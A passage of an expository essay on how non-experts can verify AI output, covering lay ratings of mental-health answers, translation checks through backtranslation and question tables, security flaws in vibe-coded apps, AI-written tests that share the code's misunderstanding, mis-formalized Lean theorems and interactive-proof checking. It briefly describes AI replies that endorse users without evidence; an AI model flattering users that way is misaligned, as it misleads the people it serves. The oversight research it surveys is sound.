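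None of these studies varied fluency alone. The answers that were easier to read also gave different advice, so the evidence that fluency misleads lay raters is partly circumstantial. A cleaner experiment would adapt Leike's method of planting flaws by putting the same error into a fluent and an awkward version of one answer.

### What the person asking can judge

Professionals value comfort and clarity too, so ordinary users who prefer a warm, clear AI answer are not necessarily making a beginner's mistake. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025) took 90 questions that people had sent to licensed therapists online and paired one therapist's answer to each with an answer from ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama. They showed a selection to 150 ordinary users and 23 licensed therapists without saying which answers came from AI. Both groups rated the AI answers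 as clearer, more respectful and more supportive than the therapists' answers.

Wang and colleagues removed any harmful answers beforehand, so the study cannot show whether either group would have noticed dangerous advice. Despite the AI system's high ratings, 74% of participants would have preferred a human therapist if they needed support themselves.

Patients have a good claim to judge whether an answer is clear and comforting, since they need no medical training to know that they are confused or feel calmer. An accurate answer is of little use to a patient who cannot follow it. Prakash and colleagues had survivors rate actionability for a similar reason, believing that only people who had lived through such abuse could judge it. A spyware expert would not know, for example, who pays a survivor's phone bill, which can affect whether the survivor can act on the advice.

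Most of the lay raters in these studies, however, were reading strangers' questions and had to imagine whether a reply would comfort someone else. Even the survivors judged answers to other people's questions. Low agreement among these raters does not show that people are bad at judging whether a reply comforts them.

The person asking may also know things that a trained rater cannot. The woman whose sister cancelled dinner has known her sister all her life and could be right about her. A counsellor can see that a reply claims to know the sister's motives without enough evidence, but cannot tell from the post whether the claim is true. However, the woman cannot readily judge at the time how the reply's agreement will affect her. She may feel better at once, stop calling her sister and regret it months later. Chi and colleagues did not follow anyone over time, so much of the endorsement their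 lay raters missed might have been harmless.

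## Translation into a language the user cannot read

Someone who asks an AI system to translate a notice into a language she doesn't know can't read the result, unlike a person reading a chatbot's reply about a cancelled dinner, who at least understands every sentence. However closely she looks, she can't tell whether the translation is fluent or accurate. She would need to learn a whole language, which a one-page instruction sheet can't teach. But she has one advantage over the company owner, who doesn't know what her clause ought to contain. She can read the original notice, so she knows exactly what the translation should mean.

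Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, tested how well people can judge translations into a language they can barely read, with and without help. They recruited 73 English speakers in the United States who could read at most some Spanish words and very simple sentences. Each participant saw 20 English sentences of COVID-19 information with Spanish translations, and imagined that a Spanish-speaking neighbour needed the information. For each translation, participants decided whether it was safe to share or needed a bilingual person to review it first. They then decided again with one of four randomly assigned aids. One person failed both attention checks, which left 72 people, 18 for each aid.

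Five bilingual people judged the translations, and the majority rated ten safe to share and ten unsafe. Measured against those ratings, participants without an aid were right about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They may have recognized a few words, since Spanish shares an alphabet and much vocabulary with English.

### One message and four aids

Suppose the English message is "You must keep the windows open when visitors come" and the translation is "Debería mantener las ventanas cerradas cuando vengan visitas". The translation has two errors. "Cerradas" means "closed", and "debería" means "should", not "must".

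The first of the aids was error highlighting. A program that estimates translation quality coloured the Spanish words it classified as errors, with different colours for minor, major and critical ones. The user in the example might see "cerradas" marked as critical. She would know that something could be wrong, but not what the word means or whether the program is right.

The second aid was a short assessment of the translation, written by the AI model Llama 3. It might state that the Spanish wrongly asks people to close their windows, which the user needs to know, or that the translation is accurate and natural. She can't check either statement against the Spanish.

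The third aid was backtranslation, translating the output back into the original language. Google Translate might turn the Spanish into "You must keep the windows closed when visitors come". The user can then see that "open" has become "closed".

The fourth aid was a table of questions and answers. An AI model wrote questions about the original English, then answered each one twice, once from the original and once from the backtranslation. Matching answers appeared in orange and different answers in blue. For the message about windows, the table might look like this:

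| Question | Answer from the original | Answer from the backtranslation | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| How should people keep the windows? | Open | Closed | Blue |
| When should they do this? | When visitors come | When visitors come | Orange |
| Is it compulsory? | Yes | Yes | Orange |

The last row is misleading. The Spanish "debería" ("should") only recommends the action, but the backtranslation turns it back into "must", so the answers match. The user would still hold this translation back because of the mistake about the windows. But if someone corrected "cerradas" and left "debería", the backtranslation could match her message word for word. Every row would then be orange, and she would probably share the translation. Highlights or a written explanation might still reveal the error, because the programs that produce them work from the Spanish.

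### What the aids changed

| Aid | Correct without it | Correct with it | Gain in percentage points | Decisions changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 59.3% | 64.7% | 5.4 | 10.0% |
| Written explanation | 63.4% | 69.3% | 5.9 | 13.3% |
| Backtranslation | 60.3% | 71.6% | 11.3 | 7.2% |
| Question table | 65.9% | 76.5% | 10.6 | 7.8% |

Ki and colleagues report gains for individual aids of 18.7% for backtranslation, 16.1% for the question table and 9.31% for explanations. These look larger than the average improvement of 8.32 percentage points because they are relative to the starting accuracy.

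People with the question table made the most correct decisions, but they had also done best without it. Backtranslation produced a slightly larger gain, and the two aids did not differ significantly in final accuracy. The gain from explanations was statistically significant, while the slightly smaller gain from highlights was not. With only 18 people per aid, such small differences are weak evidence that one aid works better than another.

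Every group had an aid for the second decision, so some of the improvement may have come from looking again. This is unlikely to explain much of it, since a second look at the Spanish gives little new information to someone who can't read it. In the chick-sexing experiment, people who tried again without the instruction sheet did not improve. Looking again also cannot explain why some aids helped more than others, because every group did it.

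### Comparing English with English

Backtranslation and the question table probably helped more because they let the user compare two English sentences or two short English answers, which she could already do, instead of judging Spanish she could not read. The same approach could work wherever someone can convert an output into terms the judge already understands, provided that the conversion preserves the errors.

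Participants' comments fit this account. One person complained that the highlights didn't show what the marked words meant. Another liked the explanations: "Gave me the answers. I don't know Spanish." People with the question table said they went back to a phrase when its answers were blue, and one noticed that a symptom was mild in one version and severe in the other.

Participants' helpfulness ratings did not show the same difference. On a scale from 1 to 5, explanations, backtranslation and the question table all scored 4.39, while highlights scored 3.83. Participants apparently found a verdict as helpful as the means of reaching one, even though the verdict improved their decisions only about half as much. Developers who chose an aid by users' ratings would have no reason to avoid explanations.

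But explanations were not worse in every respect. The results look different when good and bad translations are counted separately:

| Aid | Bad translations held back (sensitivity) | Good translations shared (specificity) |
|---|---|---|
| None, all groups together | 50.9% | 73.3% |
| Error highlights | 54.6% | 75.3% |
| Written explanation | 68.1% | 70.9% |
| Backtranslation | 62.2% | 80.5% |
| Question table | 68.7% | 84.8% |

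People who read explanations caught about as many bad translations as people with the question table, and somewhat more than people with backtranslations, but they lost their advantage by holding back good translations. Ki and colleagues use "over-reliance" for any change from a right decision to a wrong one, and 31 of the 48 such changes in the explanation group were decisions not to share a good translation. The aids differed little in how often they led people to make the more dangerous change, from holding back a bad translation to sharing it. This happened 16 times with highlights, 17 with explanations, 16 with backtranslation and 12 with the question table, out of 360 decisions in each group.

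Half the good translations contained a small planted error, such as a misspelling or an unusual word order. An explanation that correctly mentioned one of these errors might have persuaded a reader that the translation was unsafe. A backtranslation would often remove the misspelling, which helps here because the misspelling did not matter.

Even with the best aid, people still shared nearly a third of the bad translations. Some of these may have involved differences in English that were easy to overlook. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026) tested English speakers who judged translations through backtranslation, reading them after they had been translated back into English. They gave higher ratings to a version designed to stay close to the source when the texts were simple stories, but the researchers detected no difference for literary and philosophical prose. The experiment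 used only two texts of each kind, and the two kinds also differed in length and period, so it is unclear what made the second kind harder. The results suggest that backtranslation is not always enough, because the user still has to understand the English well enough to notice what has changed.

### How the question tables cope with real errors

Ki and colleagues took their translations from a collection in which the AI model GPT-4o had deliberately altered correct translations. Nine of the ten bad translations contained an error meant to be critical, such as an omission or a changed meaning. These errors can be easier to spot than the ones a translation system makes by itself, which may involve a slightly wrong term or an ambiguous sentence.

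*AskQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) describes how the same researchers had used this collection to develop the question table. Their method first extracts separate facts from the English sentence and discards any that the sentence does not support. A model then writes questions from the remaining facts, so that the questions cover the whole message, not just its main point. To score a translation, the researchers measured how much the words in the two answers to each question overlapped, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical answers.

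On the planted errors, the average overlap was 0.815 for misspellings and 0.496 for altered meanings, so the score separated harmless errors from harmful ones fairly well. On real biomedical translations that professional translators had marked, the average was 0.736 for the mildest category and 0.688 for critical errors. The method agreed with the professionals at least as well as the other automatic measures, but the small gap suggests that many serious errors barely changed the answers. It also did poorly on changes of intensity, as when "small" becomes "very small". Accuracy on everyday translations may therefore be lower than the 76.5% in the user study.

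### Errors that disappear on the way back

The question table is only as reliable as the backtranslation it depends on. When they designed the table, Ki and colleagues thought a high-quality translation system was unlikely to mask errors. At worst, they expected it to add errors of its own, which would make users too cautious. This expectation is reasonable for many errors, but not all.

Researchers have known about the problem since at least 2005, when Harold Somers showed that a bad translation of the idiom "tit for tat" could produce perfect English when translated back. A system that translates an idiom word for word in both directions may return the original words even if the version in between is nonsense, so the user sees no sign of the error.

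Back-translation can also hide an error by correcting it, which Oksanen (2026) measured in *INVAR-Agri*. He planted errors in farm-machinery manuals in 24 languages and had a small translation model translate the altered sentences back into English. Some of the errors weakened "must" to "should" or "may". The original model kept the weaker wording in 94% of these cases and restored the correct instruction in 3%. After further training on the manufacturer's other manuals, it kept the weaker wording in 30% and restored the correct instruction in 62%. The remaining translations were too garbled to show either version. In one case, the altered Estonian said that used oil "should" be collected, and the retrained model translated this as "must".

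During the further training, the model learned the usual wording of such manuals. Their English instructions often use "must" where other languages use an imperative or some other form, so the model learned to write "must" whatever the foreign text said. Its scores on standard measures of translation quality also rose. Those measures give a backtranslation a higher score the more closely it resembles the original English, and a backtranslation that silently corrects an error resembles the original more closely than one that shows it.

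Most changed numbers still appeared in the backtranslations, even with the retrained model, which showed 93% of them. This limits what users can learn from a test of their own. Someone who knows no Finnish can change 30 to 300 in a Finnish manual and check whether 300 appears in the backtranslation. If it doesn't, the backtranslation is clearly unreliable, but if it does, they still know little about whether a weakened "must" would appear too.

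Oksanen's results come from one small model and one manufacturer, with a set of rules in place of a human reader. Larger models may hide fewer errors. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, found that leading models reproduced awkward phrasing when instructed to translate faithfully. They also found that scores from translating texts out of English and back ranked six models almost exactly as users' ratings did. But Oksanen cites earlier research that found a method can rank systems well over many texts and still be a poor guide to a single sentence, which is what a user has to judge.

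A model can instead compare the original with the translation directly. Oksanen trained one to do this, and it caught 91% of the planted errors. But when he checked 20 of its alerts on unaltered Finnish translations, only one identified a real difference. Most of the others arose because Finnish expresses obligation or prohibition differently from English. A user who could not read Finnish would have had no way of knowing that these alerts were false.

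### Doctors who could not read Chinese

People were using backtranslation long before these experiments. *Translation in the Hands of Many* (2025) notes that ordinary users often do it by hand to gain confidence in a translation. That confidence may be misplaced. In a 2021 study by Zouhar and colleagues, people who had to book a hotel room in a language they did not speak became much more confident when they saw a backtranslation, but the translations of their messages were no better.

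Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, found more reason to recommend backtranslation. They asked 65 doctors who knew no Chinese whether they would give patients Google's Chinese translations of 28 sentences from emergency-department discharge instructions. The doctors decided first without help, then with either a backtranslation or an automatic quality label indicating how much of the meaning the translation had kept. Three bilingual doctors provided the reference judgements.

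The quality labels improved the doctors' decisions overall, on a score that rewards confident correct decisions and penalizes confident wrong ones. The average rose from 11.2 to 19.6 with the labels, but only from 7.9 to 8.6 with backtranslation. However, doctors were more likely to hold back the dangerous translations when they had backtranslation. One sentence told a patient how often to take two antibiotics, and the error in its translation could have caused serious harm. With backtranslation, 94% of the doctors held it back, compared with 53% of those who saw the quality label. The bilingual doctors considered the garbled translation of an epilepsy diagnosis life-threatening, and 97% of the doctors with backtranslation held it back, compared with 80% of those with the label.

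A general quality score can miss such errors because one wrong word may leave most of a sentence intact. Two of the nine translations that posed at least a moderate risk received the label for consistent meaning. A doctor reading the backtranslation can use medical knowledge to identify the words that matter to the patient's treatment, without knowing Chinese. Yet the doctors had less confidence in backtranslation (1.6 out of 5) than in the quality labels (2.6).

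Both this study and the Spanish one used a far higher share of bad translations than users would normally see. An earlier evaluation of Google Translate, which Mehandru and colleagues cite, found a risk of significant clinical harm in 2% of Spanish sentences and 8% of Chinese ones. If 2 of 100 Spanish sentences were bad, and a user with a question table did as well as the participants in the Spanish study, she would flag about 16 sentences, only one or two of them bad. If a bilingual reviewer is available, checking 16 sentences is much less work than checking 100, but the reviewer would not see any bad sentences the user had failed to flag.

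A program can also use backtranslation to choose which passages a reviewer checks. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) reports a test on English translations of Pali, an ancient Indian language. A program translated the English back into Pali and measured how much of the original wording had been lost. In a sample with unusually many risky passages, reviewing the 20% with the highest risk scores would have found 67.1% of the major errors. Choosing passages with a score that did not use backtranslation would have found slightly more, 71.0%.

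### The reader at the other end

The neighbour who receives a Spanish message has the opposite problem, because she can read the translation but not the English original. Backtranslation would only give her more English. She can judge whether the Spanish makes sense, but an instruction to keep the windows closed would make sense even if it were a mistranslation.

In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington read Spanish messages with English translations and choose which of two pictures matched each message. One message about stepping on letters and signs in many languages was mistranslated as "Write letters and signs of many languages." The correct picture showed a floor covered in characters, and the wrong one showed a wall of handwritten notes. Visitors with little or no Spanish chose less accurately when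 a translation was misleading in this way, but those with good Spanish did not.

The 63 visitors who knew no Spanish also failed to notice awkward English, such as "a bristle instrument" for a stringed instrument, which other English speakers had noticed when the researchers prepared the materials. They were not especially confident in their choices. Xiao and colleagues conclude that such users often rely on a translation because they don't know how else to proceed, rather than because they believe it is correct. After losing points because of misleading translations, visitors were more likely to say they had compared the English with the Spanish, but this did not help those who could not read Spanish.

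## Programs and proofs: what running, testing and machine checking settle

A person who can't read code has one advantage over the museum visitors who couldn't read Spanish, because she can run a program and watch what it does. Suppose a physiotherapist asks an AI system for an online booking system, and an hour later it is working. She books a trial appointment, sees it in her calendar and gets a reminder by email. These outcome checks take no knowledge of programming. This way of making software is called vibe coding, in which people describe what they want, run the result and ask for changes until it seems right, while reading little or none of the code.

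### What a working application leaves out of sight

Suppose the web address of the trial appointment ends in 1041. If a client can change that to 1042 and read someone else's medical notes, the system has a serious flaw, but nobody who uses it normally will notice. The physiotherapist is also unlikely to find out what happens when two clients book the same slot in the same second, or how hard the code will be to change next year.

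Many applications that run have security flaws. Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, had two AI coding tools build 400 web applications, and 386 of them ran. Standard scanning programs then reported 6,721 possible problems, about 17 per application. Most were low-severity or informational, and Andročec did not confirm that an attacker could exploit any of them.

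Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) provide better evidence in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, because they checked whether the flaws they found were real. They examined 200 applications already online, from open-source projects in which AI had written at least 90% of the code. They found at least one vulnerability in 91% of the applications, and rated about two-thirds of all the vulnerabilities critical or high in severity. One healthcare platform exposed a large amount of customer information because it did not properly control access to it. Some of the builders may have been professional programmers, so the 91% is not a failure rate for people who can't program.

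A user can ask for security without understanding it. For half of Andročec's applications, the request included an extra paragraph of requirements, such as storing passwords safely and letting users act only on their own records. These applications had about a third fewer reported problems. Like the instruction sheet for chick sexing, the paragraph lets a novice use an expert's categories. But people with that sheet could see the bead for themselves, whereas the physiotherapist can't see whether the AI system has done what the paragraph asks. The paragraph also had a side effect she would not have expected, roughly doubling the number of outside software packages the applications relied on. This led to more serious warnings about flaws in those packages, even as the applications' own code improved.

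Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, gave AI agents 186 programming tasks and ran separate tests of whether the new feature worked and whether it was secure. The best agent's code worked in 57% of tasks, but about four-fifths of the working solutions failed the security tests. The models tested are now old, and the researchers chose tasks on which human programmers had once introduced a vulnerability.

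### What people say they check and what they catch

People who vibe code mostly know that the resulting code may have hidden faults. Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026), in *From Prompting to Verification*, surveyed 162 of them: 54 with no programming background, 54 novices and 54 professionals. All three groups tended to agree that the code is useful for quick prototypes but often flawed, and their answers did not differ significantly on any of the six questions about quality.

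The groups differed more in how they dealt with faults. About 45% of the professionals said they always check the code before using it, and the only people who said they never check it were non-developers. Non-developers were also more likely than professionals to ask the AI system to try again instead of debugging, and to give up because they could not understand the code.

This gap is narrower than it sounds, because the groups did not differ significantly on whether they tested or reviewed the code carefully, or on whether they ran it without checking it first. Respondents may also have meant different things by "checking". A professional might mean reading the code, while the physiotherapist who clicked through her booking system could truthfully say that she always checks. The survey recorded only what people said about themselves, so it can't show who would have caught a fault.

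Fawzy and colleagues also found that people who spent more hours a week coding without AI reported checking more often. Once the researchers accounted for these hours and for people's use of AI tools, group membership no longer predicted checking. Practice may therefore matter more than job title, though people who like to check their work may also be more likely to keep coding by hand. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2025), an earlier review by the same researchers, drew on 518 accounts from blogs, forums and articles, in which many people skipped testing or handed it back to the AI system.

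In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) observed 36 people who knew at least basic Python as they built small functions with an AI coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code was correct, in some it visibly failed the checks provided, and in others it had a silent defect, meaning that it passed those checks but broke a requirement. The researchers had warned all participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

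Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects. The rate was 17% for self-described beginners, 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Participants who often used AI agents did no better. In 34 of the 43 cases where people missed a defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

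The time people spent on a task was a better sign of whether they had fixed the silent defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, although some of the extra time probably went on fixing it. Seeing the agent fail may also have made them more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

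All these participants could read the code if they chose to. Someone who can't has to rely on the program's behaviour and the AI system's description of it. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) tested reliance on such descriptions with marketing and sales staff. An AI model wrote and ran code to analyse a television company's sales, and the staff read a plain-language account of its methods and results. The researchers made sure that the account matched the code, warned readers that the AI system often made mistakes, and offered the best performers a bonus.

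One task was to find how much sales would rise if the company chose the best price between $800 and $1,200. Five of ten people noticed that the AI system had tried only $1,000. In a second experiment, the researchers set out the method in numbered steps, and eight of nine people noticed the mistake. When the researchers also listed alternatives to each step, only four of nine noticed it, perhaps because the alternatives were technical and drew attention away from a simple mistake.

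Most people also failed to object when the AI system explained sudden peaks in sales without considering holidays. Noticing that omission takes knowledge of marketing but not programming. Like the readers of medical advice, they noticed wrong statements more readily than omissions. The model was older, and the groups were small.

Professional training helps only up to a point. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) observed 13 experienced developers using AI agents. Nine, working in their own fields, carefully reviewed every change. Three who were working on unfamiliar tasks did not necessarily read the code, and mainly watched the agent's decisions and the program's output. In an experiment reported in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), none of 44 professional developers produced a fully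 secure program, with or without an AI assistant. Many did not realize their programs were insecure, even though they knew the researchers would assess security.

People's ability to maintain the code is harder to observe, because maintenance problems appear later. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) tests for some of these problems early by having 59 computer science students build a program with AI and then extend it. Students who used coding agents got more done at first than those who used a chatbot, but they understood the code less well, which made it harder to extend.

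### Who decides what to test

A software test consists of an input and the output that the program should give. The computer runs the program on that input and checks whether the actual output matches. The physiotherapist can't tell whether the code is right, but she can say whether a client who cancels two hours before an appointment should have to pay. If she says yes and the program charges nothing, she has found a fault without reading any code.

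A test is only as good as its expected answer, so it matters who supplies that answer. Suppose she never mentioned late cancellations, and the AI system assumed that they are free. If it also writes the tests, it will probably write one that expects a charge of zero, and the program will pass. All the tests can pass even though the program does the wrong thing, because the program and the tests are based on the same misunderstanding.

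In some tools, therefore, the AI system writes candidate tests and the user says which ones a correct program should pass. TiCoder is one such tool. *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (2026) compares TiCoder with other ways of involving people, including a new method based on literate programming, in which a readable explanation accompanies the code. The new method led to correct programs more often than the earlier ones, but only eight people took part in the main study.

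A user who judges every proposed test correctly can still miss faults that nobody thought to test for. The physiotherapist knows her cancellation policy, but may not think to test what happens when a client edits a web address or books an appointment in the hour skipped when the clocks go forward. Zhao and colleagues knew which security vulnerabilities to test for because human programmers had already found and fixed each one. Specialists in the subject may notice errors that tests miss, even in code they did not write. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) mentions a physicist who, while supervising a coding agent, spotted a physically invalid calculation in a program that had passed its numerical tests.

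### When another AI system finds the fault

An AI-written critique can supply the missing idea, much as Leike hoped that bug reports would help programmers. If a second AI system reports that any client can read any appointment, the physiotherapist can check the outcome herself by logging in as a made-up client, changing the number in the web address and seeing what appears. A general critique, such as that the code handles sessions insecurely, is much less useful to her because she can't test it.

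In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticize code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. Reviewers who worked with the model reported fewer imaginary bugs than it did alone and caught about as many real ones. However, those reviewers could reject bad critiques because they knew how to program.

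The audit by Deng and colleagues shows how much sorting newer critics can require. They ran two AI coding agents, each with two sets of security instructions, on each of the 200 applications and got 11,150 reports. Many described the same flaw in different words. Merging duplicates and removing flaws that AI had not introduced left 2,125 candidates. Another agent traced whether an attacker could reach each flaw and tried a harmless attack on the live application, which reduced the count to 1,287. Two of the researchers reviewed these independently, and the final count was 1,186.

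About 44% of the 2,125 candidates were therefore not confirmed. A non-programmer who received the unsorted list for her own application would have had about eleven warnings, five of them unconfirmed, and no obvious way to tell which. If she asked the AI system to fix all eleven, it might add complexity or break something that worked. She could check some of the fixes by running the program again, but that would not show her whether a fix had created a new security hole.

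A critic that misses a flaw does more harm, because a non-expert may take the lack of a warning as approval. Deng and colleagues used four audits for each application to reduce this risk, but could not count the vulnerabilities that all four missed. In the survey by Fawzy and colleagues, all three groups tended to agree that they ask the AI system to find or fix its own mistakes. A system that misunderstood the request when it wrote the code may well misunderstand it again when it checks the code.

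### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Tests cover only the cases somebody runs, whereas a mathematical proof can cover infinitely many. Mathematicians increasingly check proofs with Lean, a programming language and proof checker. Somebody first writes the theorem in Lean's formal language, using precise definitions, and a person or an AI system then writes the proof in the same language. Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, checks that every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results, and Lean rejects the proof if any step fails.

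Lean's kernel checks a proof the same way regardless of its length, who wrote it or how persuasive it sounds. A reader has to trust that the kernel works and confirm that the author added no extra assumptions, which Lean can list. Someone who knows no mathematics can run the check. A successful check shows that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but not that the statement means what people think it means.

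Here is a small example. Euclid proved that there is no largest prime number: for every number *n*, there is a number *p* that is greater than *n* and prime. Suppose an AI system formalizes this as follows:

*For every n, there is a p such that if p is greater than n, then p is prime.*

This looks nearly the same, but it can be proved very briefly by choosing *p* = 0. Zero is never greater than *n*, so the condition "if *p* is greater than *n*" is false, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. Lean would correctly accept this proof, but it has nothing to do with primes. The same mistake would give a one-line "proof" that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two, a far harder problem than Euclid's.

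A statement can also go wrong because of its definitions. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because the natural numbers include no negatives. Dividing by zero also gives 0, since every operation has to return something. These conventions are harmless to people who know them, but a formula copied from a textbook may have a different meaning in Lean.

A 2026 result shows how much can depend on a few words in a mathematical statement. In September, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. The proof showed that the equations of fluid flow can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In November, the mathematicians Tristan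 Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof, also computer-checkable, that blow-up can occur with no outside force.

These are different theorems, and a proof checker accepts a valid proof of either. The official description of the prize problem allows an outside force as long as it is smooth and dies away, so somebody has to confirm that the formal definition of the force includes those conditions. If it accidentally allowed a force that itself became infinite, blow-up would be easy to prove, and the proof would be correct but worthless. The definitions of a fluid's speed and of a solution to the equations need the same check.

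With Lean, a reader doesn't have to check a very long argument, only judge one statement and the definitions behind it. But that judgment still requires knowledge of the subject. A person who doesn't know what a smooth function is can't tell whether the formal definition captures it, even if Lean accepts the proof.

### Solving a problem and understanding it

Some mathematicians object that even a correct proof of the right statement can fail to provide understanding. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding, and that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark.

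Whether a machine-checked proof is enough for an overseer depends on her purpose. An engineer who needs to know whether a formula holds can rely on the proof without understanding it. Someone deciding which research to fund needs to know whether the proof contains an idea that will help with other problems, and proof checkers don't test for that.

Each submission to STOC 2027, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, must come with a video in which an author explains the work, as evidence that the authors understand their own paper. The programme committee argued in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

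A video is evidence about the author, and only indirectly about the theorem. A specialist may notice when a speaker avoids the hard step, but a less expert viewer is more likely to respond to a confident manner. An author could also rehearse an explanation that an AI system wrote. Live questions would be harder to prepare for, but would take far more of the reviewers' time.

### A result anyone can recompute

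Some discoveries need very little judgement to check. Widely used American standards for elliptic-curve cryptography, which helps secure internet traffic, depend on "seed" numbers that the National Security Agency supplied without explanation. The agency could conceivably have chosen them to create a secret weakness, or backdoor, and some people suspected that it had. In *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), Anthropic announced that an internal Claude model had taken under half an hour to work out where the seeds came from. An ordinary random number generator, started from the clock, had produced them.

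Anyone with the starting value can run the generator, if they have it, and compare the output with the published seeds. Each seed is 160 bits long, so a chance match is practically impossible. Filippo Valsorda, who had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result. Nobody has to follow the model's reasoning or trust Anthropic to check it, and a person who can't program can ask any programmer to repeat the calculation.

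Unlike in the Navier–Stokes case, the check here uses seeds that were public long before anyone explained them, so nobody has to judge whether a formal statement captures them. People still have to judge what the origin of the seeds implies. An ordinary generator makes a backdoor much less plausible, because it left the agency less freedom to choose, but the recomputation does not by itself prove that the curves are secure.

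### How many small checks are enough

Most claims have no such decisive check, and a person may have time to examine only parts of them. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) worked out when partial checks justify accepting a claim. They build on interactive proofs from computer science, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover who may be lying. Here the prover is an AI system and the verifier is a person who makes mistakes.

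The method needs two limits on error to hold in each round, whatever the AI system has said so far. A false claim must pass a correctly performed check with probability at most *q*, and the person must perform the check correctly with probability at least *c*.

A false claim is certain to fail only if the person does the check properly and the check exposes the error. In the worst case, every bungled check counts as a pass. The probability that a false claim passes one round is therefore at most

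*r* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*)

The person starts with an evidence score of 1 and divides it by *r* each time the claim passes a check. She accepts the claim when the score reaches 1/*δ*, where *δ* is the risk she is willing to take of accepting a false claim. She rejects it if a check fails or she runs out of time first. Zhang and colleagues proved that this procedure accepts a false claim with a probability of at most *δ*, however the AI system adapts its answers.

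The first step of the proof is that the score does not grow on average when a claim is false, because it is divided by *r* with a probability of at most *r* and otherwise falls to zero. A score that starts at 1, never goes below zero and does not grow on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20.

The guarantee for true claims uses a third number, *a*, the lowest probability that an honest AI system gives an adequate answer in a round. If *K* passes are enough to reach the threshold in the time available, the person accepts a true claim with probability at least (*a* × *c*)^*K*, or the product of the separate values if they vary between rounds. Unlike the first guarantee, this one depends on the AI system being honest and fairly reliable.

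One of the researchers' examples is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose the two tables are

A = (1, 2 / 3, 4) and B = (2, 0 / 1, 2),

with a slash between the rows. The correct product is (4, 4 / 10, 8), but the AI system answers (4, 4 / 10, 9). To check it without working out the whole product, the person tosses a coin for each column of the answer and adds up the columns that come up heads. She adds up the same columns of B, multiplies A by the resulting single column, and compares.

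| Columns chosen | Calculated from A and B | Calculated from the AI system's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Pass |
| First | 4, 10 | 4, 10 | Pass |
| Second | 4, 8 | 4, 9 | Fail |
| Both | 8, 18 | 8, 19 | Fail |

Two of the four equally likely choices expose the error. For tables of any size, a wrong answer passes with a probability of at most one half, so *q* = 0.5. Suppose the person does each check correctly at least 99% of the time, and the AI system gives an adequate answer at least 99% of the time. Then *r* = 1 − 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505. If she wants at most a 5% risk of accepting a false claim, the score has to reach 20:

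| Checks passed | Evidence score | Highest chance that a false claim gets this far | Lowest chance that a true claim gets this far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.98 | 50.5% | 98.0% |
| 4 | 15.4 | 6.5% | 92.3% |
| 5 | 30.4 | 3.3% | 90.4% |
| 6 | 60.3 | 1.7% | 88.6% |

She needs at least five checks, but six would be too many if she also wants to accept true claims at least 90% of the time. Each extra check makes her more likely to catch a false claim, but it also gives a true claim another chance to fail by accident.

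Zhang and colleagues compared five such checks with multiplying two 20-by-20 tables directly. They assumed that the full multiplication would be so tiring that a person would get it right only 93.8% of the time, so the risk of accepting a wrong answer could be as high as 6.2%, above the 5% target. With five small checks, the risk was at most 3.3%. But these reliability figures are assumptions, and when the researchers halved the assumed mental load of the full multiplication, it met the targets too.

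Small checks can also be nearly useless. Suppose an AI system claims that a conference schedule satisfies 100 requirements, such as that no speaker is in two rooms at once. If only one requirement is broken, checking one at random has a 1% chance of picking it. An organizer who does each check correctly 90% of the time would need 332 random checks to reduce her risk of missing the broken requirement to 5%, and she would almost certainly make a mistake in at least one of them. Checking all 100 requirements once would be much quicker.

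The physiotherapist can't use the method to show that her booking system is secure, because nobody can give her a complete list of requirements or the probability that a check will expose a flaw. Zhang and colleagues limit their guarantee to claims that are definitely true or false, and to the formalized version of each claim, so the method can't correct a badly stated theorem either.

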